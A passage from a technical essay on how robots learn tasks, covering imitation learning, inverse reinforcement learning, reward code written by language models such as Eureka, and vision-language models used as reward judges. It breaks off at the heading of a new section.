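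To get the better bound, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The policy attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats. The policy therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes. This works well only if mistakes are reversible. If the robot drops a glass, even an expert can't undo it, and u may be close to T, which brings back the first bound.

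### Acting in chunks

Ross and colleagues' analysis counts each action as right or wrong, but a robot arm's movements are continuous, and almost every one is slightly off. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) studies this setting, where errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, if an error grew by 5% per step, a deviation of 0.1 millimetres would reach 13 millimetres after 100 steps.

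One remedy is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before the policy uses new observations. π0.7 predicts 50 actions at a time and executes the first 15 or 25. A robot that takes 50 actions per second therefore moves for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds without using new observations.

A robot can do better by looking less often, because a learned policy can respond badly to its own small errors. A slight displacement leads to a slightly wrong action, which causes a larger displacement, and so on. During a chunk, the policy can't react to the displacement, which shrinks by itself if the robot is stable without the policy's feedback. Many arms are stable in this sense because a simple controller keeps pulling them towards the commanded position.

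Zhang and colleagues proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential growth in such systems, and that the chunks don't have to be very long. The robot has to execute the chunk, because predicting many actions and using only the first doesn't give the same protection. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply.

Chunking isn't enough for a system that is unstable without constant feedback, such as a humanoid keeping its balance. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns only from clean demonstrations will make errors that grow exponentially in such a system. They therefore add small random disturbances to the expert's movements in some of the recordings, but store the action the expert intended, so the policy learns how the expert corrects small deviations.

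### Teaching a robot to recover

Ordinary demonstrations contain few such corrections, because operators try to record the task going well. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found that only 3.68% of the recordings showed the robot returning to a familiar position after something went wrong.

Hu and colleagues therefore collected recoveries on purpose. An operator watched the policy attempt a task and took control when it was about to fail. The operator first moved the robot back to a position like those in the policy's training data, then completed the current stage of the task, and the attempt ended there. The researchers added the operator's part to the training data and still trained the policy by imitation.

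Hu and colleagues tested their method on a five-stage task, putting a shirt on a hanger and hanging it on a rack. With five hours of data, the policy succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system had reached 75% with about 89 hours of data, or 5,345 demonstrations. The two projects used different robots, and a gap of three percentage points could easily be chance, so the main result is that the new policy needed much less data. In a comparison on their own robot, their method needed at most half as much data as training on ordinary demonstrations.

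Being able to recover from failures makes a robot much more likely to finish the whole task. Suppose it completes each stage 70% of the time. With one try per stage, it completes all five in 0.7⁵ = 17% of attempts. If it can always back out of a failure and gets three tries per stage, it completes each stage 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% of the time, and all five 87% of the time. Backing out is also often easier to learn than the stage itself, because the robot can start again from many positions, while the collar has to go onto the hanger in just the right way.

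Zhang and colleagues' theory suggests that adding disturbances once, before any training, is enough to teach recovery. Hu and colleagues argue that people need to correct the mistakes a policy actually makes. Both may be right about different tasks. The proof for added disturbances assumes that the robot and its surroundings respond smoothly to small changes in its actions, which isn't true when, for example, a hanger catches on a collar.

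### Inferring what the person wanted

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from recorded demonstrations. A robot can then use that reward to work out its own way to do the task, even if its arms or the cabinet in front of it differ from those in the recordings.

The main obstacle is that many rewards fit the same demonstrations, as Ng and Russell observed in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated one. Potential-based shaping gives infinitely many more candidates, because it changes the reward without changing the best policy.

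Other candidate reward functions match on the recordings but differ in other situations. In fifty recordings of someone opening a drawer, "the drawer is 54 millimetres open" and "the handle is 54 millimetres closer to the robot" are true at the same moments. But if the cabinet is light, a robot trained on the second reward could earn it by dragging the whole cabinet forward without opening the drawer.

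*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), by Ziebart and colleagues, narrows the choice by assuming that people usually act well but not perfectly. If actions have predictable results, the probability that a person produces a particular trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt) is

P(trajectory) = exp(R) / Z

where R is the trajectory's total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. The algorithm looks for the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most probable.

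Suppose there are only three trajectories: pulling the drawer straight out, pulling it out hesitantly, and missing the handle. If their total rewards are 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Under the zero reward, each has a probability of a third. Ten recordings of straight pulls are therefore about 1,000 times more probable under the first reward than under the zero reward, so the algorithm rejects the zero reward.

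Some ambiguity remains, because adding the same amount to every trajectory's total reward doesn't change the probabilities. Also, no calculation can distinguish between the two drawer rewards unless at least one recording does.

For camera images, there are far too many possible trajectories to compute Z. Adversarial methods avoid the calculation by training a second network, the discriminator, to tell the person's behaviour from the policy's. Singh and colleagues built on one whose discriminator has the form

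D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)]

D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that action a in state s came from a demonstration rather than the policy. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy would choose that action, and f is a learned score that serves as the reward. If exp(f) is 0.6 and the policy chooses the action with probability 0.2, then D = 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, so the discriminator rates the action as more likely to have come from a demonstration. RL then makes the policy choose it more often. When the policy's probability of choosing it reaches 0.6, D falls to 0.5, which means the discriminator rates both sources as equally likely.

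Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy, which makes the reward harder to hack. If the policy reaches a strange state that scores well, the next round of discriminator training uses that state as an example of the policy's behaviour, and the state's score falls.

### Showing only the result

Sometimes people can give the robot pictures of the finished result instead of demonstrating the whole task. A classifier trained on those pictures can then supply the reward. This takes much less work than steering the robot's arm through the task, and it lets the robot find its own method.

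Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a real robot arm in 2019. They provided 80 images of success for each of three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book on a shelf. The reward was the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability of success.

A fixed classifier is easy to fool, so the researchers added two safeguards. They used the adversarial method above, with images from the policy's attempts as the negative examples. They also had the robot regularly show a person the image that the classifier rated most likely to be a success and ask whether it was one. False positives always have high ratings, so the person checked the images where the policy was most likely to be exploiting a mistake.

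| Task | Robot time | Questions | Fixed classifier | Questions only | Adversarial only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The last four columns show success rates over ten trials. Ten trials are too few to show that a policy never fails, but the gap between 0% and 100% is too large to be chance. The fixed classifier's failure on all three tasks shows that success images alone weren't enough.

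Singh and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward for the cloth task, based on the gripper's distance from its final position. The arm moved straight there without draping the cloth, because the reward didn't measure the cloth. In the bookshelf task, the classifier accepted a book in any empty slot, and the robot usually chose the nearest. A reward for matching one picture would have sent it to the same slot every time.

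Each classifier worked for one task, so people had to supply new images for every new task. More recent reward models learn from demonstration videos of many tasks.

### Copying a motion with a different body

Behaviour cloning requires the commands that produced the recorded movement. A recording of a person dancing contains no motor commands, and a humanoid robot would need different ones anyway because its limbs differ from a person's in length and weight. Motion tracking solves this by using a hand-written reward for matching the demonstration.

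Engineers first convert the person's movements into a sequence of poses that the robot's joints can reach, a step known as retargeting. They then train the robot in simulation with a reward for staying close to the reference pose at each moment. A typical term is

r = exp(−(error / σ)²)

where σ sets how strict the comparison is. With σ at 10 centimetres, a hand 5 centimetres from its reference position earns 0.78, and one 20 centimetres away earns only 0.02. Similar terms compare joint angles and speeds, and a few penalties discourage jerky movements. RL finds the motor commands that keep the robot close to the reference without falling over.

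This kind of reward describes only the motion, not its purpose. If a box is 20 centimetres further away than it was in the recording, a robot that tracks the motion perfectly will miss it. Engineers have to add the box to the reward or record more examples.

### Better than the teacher

A common objection is that an imitator can't be better or faster than the people it copies. Teleoperation makes this worse. Operators usually can't feel what the robot touches, and they see its movements with a delay, so they work slowly.

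One way to learn from demonstrations of mixed quality is to tell the policy which ones were good. Ai and colleagues labelled each recording in π0.7's data with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in each segment. The policy received these labels as input during training. At test time, they asked it for quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed matching roughly the fastest 15% of recordings for the task. The policy could therefore learn from mediocre recordings without copying their quality.

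They tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of their recordings. With the labels, performance kept improving as they added data, even though the average quality of the data fell, whereas more data could make the policy worse without them.

Learning from demonstrations brings a policy up to the level of the best demonstrations, and going beyond them has usually required RL. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0 took about 34 seconds on identical boxes. Generalist says GEN-1 can work faster than its demonstrations, and credits this partly to learning from experience. π0.7 folds laundry and builds boxes faster than earlier policies trained for those tasks with RL, but it learned partly from recordings of those RL-trained policies. When Ai and colleagues removed the recordings of robots working autonomously from the training data, performance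 fell on every task they compared.

The lack of failures in demonstrations is a problem for inferred rewards as well as for policies. A classifier trained only on good results has no examples of near misses. Singh and colleagues got their negative examples from the policy's own attempts, and π0.7 learned from attempts that people had marked as failures. Both methods need a robot that is already trying the task, so they come after the first demonstrations.

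### Tasks that people can't steer

Some robots are too heavy, fast or complicated for a person to steer well. In the folding test, people instead recorded the skill on light, easily controlled arms, and the policy transferred it to heavy ones. Wearable devices make the robot unnecessary for most of the data collection and record people working at their natural speed.

People can also teach π0.7 by talking to it. Its training data contained no robot recordings of loading an air fryer, but a person could guide it through the task with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then trained a second model to give those instructions, and the robot did the task about as well as it had with a person coaching it. They caution that it is hard to be sure any task is entirely new, because the training data is so large that related skills may appear in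 it under other names.

Coaching works only if the robot already has the skills the instructions require. Coaching can't teach a quadruped to trot, and no operator can steer all of its leg joints quickly enough to keep it upright. Engineers can sometimes record an animal and use motion tracking, but a formula like the fourteen-term walking reward needs no recording.

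## The case for letting a language model write the reward code

Somebody has to choose the terms of a hand-written reward function and tune their weights, usually by trial and error. A language model can write a candidate function in seconds, and a simulator can test it unattended, so a computer can run the whole cycle of writing, training and revising. The result is still a short program that people can read and change, and it takes little compute to run.

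### How Eureka searches

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built the best-known system of this kind around OpenAI's GPT-4. A person gives it a short description of the task, the part of the simulator's source code that defines the available measurements, and a fitness function, which scores how well a trained policy does the task. The search then goes through four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs. Each one returns the total reward and the value of every term in it.
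2. A training algorithm trains one policy on each program that runs without errors, and the fitness function scores the policies.
3. A script turns the best policy's training history into text, listing the value of each reward term and the fitness score at regular points during training.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program with this text and writes 16 revised programs.

Eureka repeats this for five rounds and runs the whole search five times from scratch, so it tries up to 400 programs per task.

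The text in step 3 matters because a fitness score alone doesn't show which term to change. In one search for a reward that would make a humanoid run as fast as possible, the reward was exp(speed) + exp(torso height). During training the speed term rose from about 1 to over 200, while the height term stayed at about 3.3. The prompt includes advice to rescale any term much larger than the others. GPT-4 divided the speed by 5 and the height by 10 before taking the exponentials, which cut the speed term at 5 metres per second from 148 to 2.7. It also added a penalty for effort, and the fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When Ma and colleagues left the term values out of the text, the average score on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6%.

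Many participants in Booth and colleagues' study misjudged how rewards would add up over an attempt. Eureka doesn't require this prediction, because it trains a policy and measures the result. It doesn't solve overfitting, the other problem the study found, because it keeps whatever works with one algorithm and one group of settings.

### The comparison with human experts

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including quadrupeds, a drone, an arm and pairs of dexterous hands. They report that it outperformed expert rewards on 83% of the tasks. That figure includes ties, since in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human reward on 24 of the 29 tasks (all nine from one benchmark and 15 of 20 from another).

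For the 20 two-handed tasks, the measure was the success rate. For the other nine it was

score = (Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

Each quantity on the right is the fitness of policies trained on that reward, and "sparse" means training directly on the fitness function. A score of 1 means the policies did as well as those trained on the human reward. The researchers limited each task's score to between 0 and 3, and the average improvement over all 29 tasks was 52%.

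The RL researchers who designed the benchmark tasks also wrote the human rewards that came with them. The training settings suited these rewards, which favoured the human side. Eureka's advantage was that it could choose among hundreds of programs using the same fitness function that later graded the winner, while the human side had one published reward per task. Those researchers may also have cared about things the fitness function does not measure, such as smooth movement.

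GPT-4's first attempts were worse on average than the human rewards and surpassed them only after later rounds of revision. Revision also helped when the search started from a human reward. For pouring from a kettle with two hands, the human reward led to a success rate of 11%, and one round of revision raised it to 91%. The new program used the same measurements with different scales and weights. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them, which fits what Booth and colleagues saw.

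### A generated reward for the drawer

One of the 29 tasks is opening a cabinet drawer with a robot arm. A program that Eureka produced for it comes down to this:

```python
def reward(gripper, finger_1, finger_2, handle, opening):
    reach = 1 / (1 + 20 * dist(gripper, handle))
    grasp = exp(-20 * (dist(finger_1, handle) + dist(finger_2, handle)))
    pull = exp(20 * opening)
    return reach + grasp + pull
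```

With distances in metres, the first two terms can't exceed 1. The third is 1 when the drawer is closed, 7.4 when it is open 10 centimetres and about 2,400 at 39 centimetres. The first two help the arm find the handle, and once the drawer moves, almost all the reward comes from pulling it further. The program scored 11.98 on the measure above, so its gain over the sparse reward was nearly twelve times the human-written reward's gain.

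This program uses only simulator state, and Eureka's prompt forbids any variable that the simulator doesn't provide. The search also depended on a human-written fitness function, which counts an attempt as a success if the drawer is more than 39 centimetres open. Eureka therefore started from a correct sparse reward and found a dense one that was easier to learn from.

### Transfer to a real quadruped

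The drawer program has no term for force or jerky movement, which a real robot may need even if a simulated one doesn't. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a Unitree Go1, a small quadruped that had to walk along a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second. A policy trained on a plain Eureka reward didn't walk at all. In simulation, a policy can often score higher by overexerting the robot's motors, so the search tends to favour rewards without safety penalties.

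The researchers added an instruction to the prompt asking for reward terms that keep the robot stable and its movements smooth. They also had GPT-4 choose how much to vary friction, mass and other physical properties during training, so the policy would cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. To give GPT-4 sensible limits, a script first changed one property at a time and recorded the range over which an initial policy still worked.

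| Reward | Variation in physics | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's, average of 16 versions | 1.66 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's, best version | 1.83 |
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 |

The first two rows suggest that the robot would not have walked without the safety instruction. With the same variation in physics, the generated reward and the human one performed about equally well (1.35 and 1.32), so most of DrEureka's lead came from GPT-4's choice of physics settings. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the human design trained the robot for a range of speeds and the researchers found the best of the 16 versions by testing them all on the robot.

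*DrEureka* also tested a task that had no existing reward, walking on top of a yoga ball. The real robot, loosely strapped for safety, stayed on the ball for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory and once for more than four minutes outdoors. The simulator couldn't reproduce how the ball deforms and bounces, so a generated reward can work even when the simulation is only approximate.

### Two systems that kept people involved

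In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023), engineers write simple reward terms in advance, such as the difference between the robot's height and a target height. GPT-4 turns a request into a structured description of the motion, then sets the weights and targets of the terms to match. Instead of using RL, the system has a planner that repeatedly simulates possible movements and carries out the start of the best one, so the user sees the result immediately and can ask for changes. The system reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a system that combined ready-made skills. But it can only use the terms engineers have written. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted the method for RL in *Text2Reward*, where it struggled with objects such as chairs, whose shape a single point can't describe.

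Text2Reward has GPT-4 write the whole reward program from a compact Python description of the robot and its surroundings. It relies on a user who watches videos of the trained policy and describes what should change, rather than on a fitness function. Its rewards did about as well as or better than expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, and led to a higher success rate on one drawer-opening task. For stacking cubes, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100% when the first program was reasonably good, but helped less when it was poor.

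### Better searches

These systems are now two to three years old, and much of the work since has gone into improving the search. Eureka keeps only the best program from each round, so it loses useful ideas from the others. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every program in a tree, in which each new program branches off an earlier one. To decide which branch to extend, the search computes

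priority = scaled score + λ × [√(2 ln(N + 1) / n) + model's estimate]

where n is how often the search has visited this program and N is how often it has visited the parent. If N is 10, the square root is 2.2 for a program visited once and 1.0 for one visited five times, which gives neglected branches a chance. The last term is the language model's own estimate of how promising the program is. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on, so measured scores count for more towards the end.

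The model can then change a program's structure or weights, borrow terms from high-scoring programs, review the history of a branch, or try something deliberately different. Gao and colleagues limited RF-Agent and Eureka to 80 programs each on seven of Eureka's original tasks.

| Method | Language model | Average score (human = 1) | Average without the drawer | Drawer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
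| Human reward | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 11% |
| Eureka | GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1% |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o-mini | 1.70 | 1.25 | 35% |
| Eureka | GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.19 | 52% |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o | 2.68 | 1.34 | 79% |

The drawer task strongly affects the averages because the human-written reward does so badly on it. Without that task, RF-Agent's lead over Eureka is clear with the smaller model and modest with the larger one. GPT-4o is already an old model, and a stronger one may further reduce the benefit of a clever search. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs many training runs, which take a lot of compute.

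*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of individual reward terms instead of whole programs. It weights each term using both the language model's judgement and how closely the term's value has tracked performance during training. If every new version of the pool does clearly worse than the best so far, the system returns to the previous pool. On 17 tasks, it beat baselines including Eureka and RF-Agent by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation.

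### Where generated rewards fail

A single generated reward program can make an agent perform worse than it would with no added reward. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied tasks with sparse rewards and several steps, mostly in small grid worlds where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In one task, where the agent had to cross a room containing lava, it succeeded 64% of the time with no added reward and 38% with a reward from one call to Claude Haiku 4.5.

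Two kinds of mistake were common. In the first, which Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, the program gives a bonus at every step, so the agent can collect reward without finishing the task, like the arm that earned points for moving back and forth in front of the drawer. In the second, the code is based on a wrong interpretation of a variable or an action.

Feedback on these mistakes helped a lot in some tasks. In the larger key-and-door task, the agent succeeded 2.3% of the time without an added reward and 97.6% after up to three rounds of revision. However, much of the benefit came from telling the model about the typical mistakes. When the first prompt already contained these warnings, revision had no statistically reliable advantage in any of six comparisons, and generating several programs was a competitive alternative. Results in the key-and-door task also varied far more between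 programs than between training runs on the same program. These findings support Eureka's approach of testing a batch of programs, but they come from grid worlds, which are very different from robot tasks.

A batch of programs helps only if the fitness function gives them different scores. On a hard task, every early program may score zero. Gao and colleagues therefore added the model's own estimate to their formula, but that estimate is a guess about training that hasn't happened.

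People can read generated code, but the search doesn't require anyone to. In one of Eureka's examples, a simulated hand has to turn an object, and GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The penalty is exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) for speeds above 5. It falls from nearly 1 just above that limit to 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so the fastest spinning is barely penalized. The fitness score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, so nothing in the search would have ruled the program out. An engineer who read the line carefully would catch the error.

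The dependence on simulator state is less of a problem because the reward is used only in training, as with the racing drones. The policy may still need some of the same information after training. Xie and colleagues had to estimate the positions of real cubes with a depth camera and an image-segmentation model before their arm could stack them.

### Who defines success

The most serious objection is that a person still has to specify the goal. Eureka's fitness functions all came with the benchmarks, and the search optimises whatever they measure. One benchmark description gives the task as closing an open door, while the task's name and fitness function both require opening it. A search can recover from a mistake like that because it keeps the programs that score best on the fitness function, but it can't recover from a mistake in the fitness function itself.

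Defenders can reply that a fitness function is much easier to write than a reward because it doesn't have to guide learning. For a drawer, "more than 39 centimetres open" is enough. This reply is weaker for behaviour that people recognise but can't easily measure, such as a natural way of running.

For such cases, Ma and colleagues replaced the fitness function with a person's comments. Their humanoid first learned to move in squat jumps, then waddled like a duck, then hopped on one foot. Each time, a person described the problem and GPT-4 revised the reward. One revision dropped an earlier penalty for crouching, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it. Most of the 20 people shown the results preferred this humanoid to the one from the automatic search, although it ran a little slower. But someone had to watch every version, so the process was much less automated.

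*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a model that can watch video, which compares each trained policy with the user's request and describes what is wrong. Other language models use these notes to decide which earlier program to revise and how. At the end, the system picks the policy whose notes best match the request. The researchers measured the results with a video model's rating from 1 to 5 and an accuracy score computed from simulator state, such as when each foot touched the ground.

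| Requested gait | Eureka rating | ROOT rating | Eureka accuracy | ROOT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, trot | 4.67 | 4.67 | 80% | 87% |
| Quadruped, pace | 4.56 | 4.50 | 75% | 78% |
| Quadruped, canter | 2.78 | 3.61 | 1% | 71% |
| Ant-like robot, sideways crab crawl | 2.56 | 4.44 | 2% | 48% |
| Ant-like robot, spider creep | 2.06 | 3.89 | 1% | 36% |

ROOT's advantage was largest for the unusual gaits. Across all seven tasks, including two simple running tasks, its average rating was 4.14, compared with 3.16 for Eureka and 3.56 for Language to Rewards, the best of the five earlier methods. Human evaluators favored ROOT less strongly, preferring it in 51–63% of pairwise comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

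The ratings also show a risk in using a video model this way. A trotting policy from Language to Rewards was rated 4.61 out of 5, almost as high as ROOT's, but its accuracy was 10%. Accuracy is the product of scores for staying up, keeping to the commanded speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly, so a policy that looks like a trot on video can still have low accuracy if it does badly on one of these.

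## The case for using a general vision-language model as the judge

ROOT uses a video model's feedback to revise reward code. A simpler design leaves out the code and uses the model's assessment of each attempt as the reward. The training data of a large VLM presumably includes many images of drawers. If the model can already distinguish an open drawer from a closed one, it can score an attempt from camera images and the sentence "open the drawer". Nobody has to write code for the task, record a demonstration or get the drawer's position from a simulator.

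The argument is strongest for tasks that are hard to put into code, such as folding a towel. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *RL-VLM-F* that a program may have to track different points on the cloth for each new fold. With a VLM, the user only changes the sentence describing the task. Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues (2023) ask in *FoMo rewards* how to express mathematically whether a robot has made a good cup of coffee.

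An RL algorithm needs a numerical reward, though, and there are several ways to get one from a VLM. The choice of method can determine whether the same model gives a useful reward.

### Matching an image to a sentence

The earliest method uses CLIP, a model with one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of an image and its own caption closer together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The reward is the cosine similarity between the camera image and the task description:

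R = (image · text) / (‖image‖ ‖text‖)

This is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward to train a simulated humanoid with sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". An image embedding also reflects things that have nothing to do with the task, such as the background. The researchers therefore proposed an optional adjustment that uses a second, neutral description, "a humanoid robot":

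R = 1 − ½ ‖α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g‖²

Here s, g and b are the embeddings of the image, the goal and the neutral baseline, each scaled to length 1. The term proj(s) is the point closest to s on the line through b and g. The setting α ranges from 0, where the reward is the plain cosine similarity, to 1, where it depends only on the position of proj(s) along that line.

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, with the baseline at (0, 1, 0) and the goal at (0.6, 0.8, 0). An image of a standing robot on a plain background matches the baseline exactly. An image of a kneeling robot on a busy background is at (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), where the last number comes from the background. Both images have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the goal, so the robot would gain no reward by kneeling. Setting α = 1 projects each image onto the line through the baseline and the goal, which removes the effect of the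 background. The standing robot still scores 0.8, but the kneeling one scores 0.998. In practice, values of α between 0 and 1 mostly worked better than either extreme, probably because the line doesn't capture everything that matters.

Rocamonde and colleagues tried eight poses without the adjustment. These poses had no existing reward to compare with, so one of the researchers watched 100 attempts at each and counted a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the attempt. The humanoid succeeded in every attempt at kneeling, sitting in a lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing, which may be why CLIP couldn't tell the poses apart. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this humanoid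 because its feet are round.

The results depended on how the simulation looked. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the humanoid knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%. Model size mattered even more, since the humanoid learned to kneel with the largest public CLIP model but not with any of three smaller ones. Rocamonde and colleagues took this as a sign that future models would make better rewards.

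Some weaknesses come from how CLIP learns. Lubana and colleagues describe earlier findings that it treats a sentence roughly as a bag of words. It recognises a person and a hat but not that the person is wearing the hat, and it gives "do A then B" almost the same embedding as "do B then A". *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes similarity rewards as noisy and heavily dependent on the task's wording and on how closely the camera images resemble the model's training data.

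### Asking which image is better

Newer VLMs can answer questions about images, and they are often better at comparing two images than at scoring one. RL-VLM-F builds a reward entirely from such comparisons. For opening a drawer, it works as follows:

1. The policy practises in simulation, starting with random behaviour, and the computer stores the camera images.
2. Every 4,000 steps, the system picks 40 random pairs of stored images.
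3. The VLM describes both images and any difference between them in terms of the goal, "to open the drawer". A second prompt repeats this answer and asks which image is better.
4. The system discards every pair for which the VLM is unsure or finds no difference.
5. A training algorithm fits a small image network, the reward model, to the remaining answers.
6. The system recalculates the reward of every stored step with the updated reward model, so that old and new experience have consistent scores. The policy then goes back to practising.

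Step 5 uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives images A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that B wins the comparison is

P(B beats A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

This has the same form as the maximum-entropy formula for demonstrations, with two images in place of all possible trajectories.

Suppose A shows a closed drawer and B shows it half open, and the untrained reward model scores them 0.2 and 0.5. The predicted probability that the VLM prefers B is then P = 1.65 / (1.22 + 1.65) = 0.57. If the VLM does prefer B, the loss is −log P = 0.55. Training reduces the loss by raising B's score and lowering A's. Once the scores are −0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, P is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the VLM doesn't have to assign a value to a half-open drawer.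 The reward model learns its scores from thousands of comparisons with overlapping content.

Wang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F on seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole, folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water. They used Google's Gemini-Pro as the VLM for every task except folding the cloth, where it did poorly and they used OpenAI's GPT-4V instead. RL-VLM-F outperformed rewards based on image-text similarity on every task. Those rewards, computed with CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, solved only the pole task.

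RL-VLM-F also did better than a method that asked the same VLM for a score from 0 to 1. In the drawer-opening task, most of those scores were probably 0, since the reward model trained on them gave 0 throughout even a perfect opening. A comparison can still show that one nearly closed drawer is slightly further open than another.

The researchers also labelled the pairs with each benchmark's own reward function, which should give the best result this method can reach. The VLM's labels did as well or better on six of the seven tasks, all but the cloth task. They did better on the sweeping task, possibly because the hand-written reward includes a term for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for pushing it into a hole. On most tasks, the final policies also matched those trained directly on the ground-truth reward.

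The VLM's answers were far from perfect, but it gave more right answers than wrong ones on every task, and it was generally more accurate when the images differed more. The resulting rewards were noisy as the task progressed, though in two of the three robot-arm tasks they were highest when the task was most complete.

However, the set-up was quite favourable. For the three robot-arm tasks, Wang and colleagues started the gripper close to the object, centred the camera on it and made the robot invisible in the images so that it wouldn't interfere with the VLM's judgements. The policy also received exact positions from the simulator, so the experiments show that the reward can be computed without simulator state, but not that the whole system can work without it. The reward model scores single images, so its scores don't reflect whether the robot reached the result gently or violently.

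### Asking how much of the task is done

A comparison doesn't show how much of the task is left. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro what percentage of the task was complete at each of 30 frames from a video. They call the method generative value learning (GVL).

When the model was given the frames in order, its completion percentages rose steadily whether or not the robot was making progress. It had apparently learned that later frames show more progress, so it could answer without relying much on the images. GVL therefore shuffles the frames so that the model has to estimate progress from what each one shows. The first frame stays in place as a reference, because a video of a drawer opening looks like one of a drawer closing when played backwards. The model also gives all its estimates in one response, which keeps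 them consistent.

The researchers checked the percentages without training a policy. They put the frames back in order and measured the rank correlation between the percentages and time, which they call value-order correlation (VOC). If five frames in order receive 0, 20, 15, 60 and 100%, one adjacent pair is out of order and the VOC is 0.9. The VOC is 1 if the percentages rise with every frame, and it averages 0 for random answers.

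On recordings from RT-1, a large set of robot demonstrations, GVL had an average VOC of 0.74, compared with −0.08 when the model received one frame at a time. GVL scored much lower on 250 two-handed tasks, with a median of 0.12. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised the median to 0.37. The example could also be a video of a person doing the task.

Ma and colleagues used GVL to improve imitation learning on a real two-armed robot. They gave an action more weight in training if GVL's estimate of task completion rose after it.

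| Task | Successes in 10 trials, plain imitation | Successes with GVL | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a banana | 5 | 7 | 0.73 |
| Fold a dress | 7 | 7 | 0.66 |
| Close a laptop | 6.5 | 9 | 0.59 |
| Put a bowl in a rack | 6 | 7 | 0.57 |
| Hand over a pen | 0 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| Remove gears | 7 | 4.67 | 0.19 |
| Open a drawer | 6 | 4 | 0.09 |

GVL helped or made no difference on the five tasks with a high VOC and hurt performance on the two with a low VOC. Ten trials per task are too few to establish a difference on any one task, but the pattern is plausible. The camera looked straight down and didn't show clearly how far the drawer was open, which can cause even a model that recognizes open drawers to fail. GVL is also less suited to repetitive tasks such as stirring or wiping, where frames have no single correct order.

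### Using the probability of "True"

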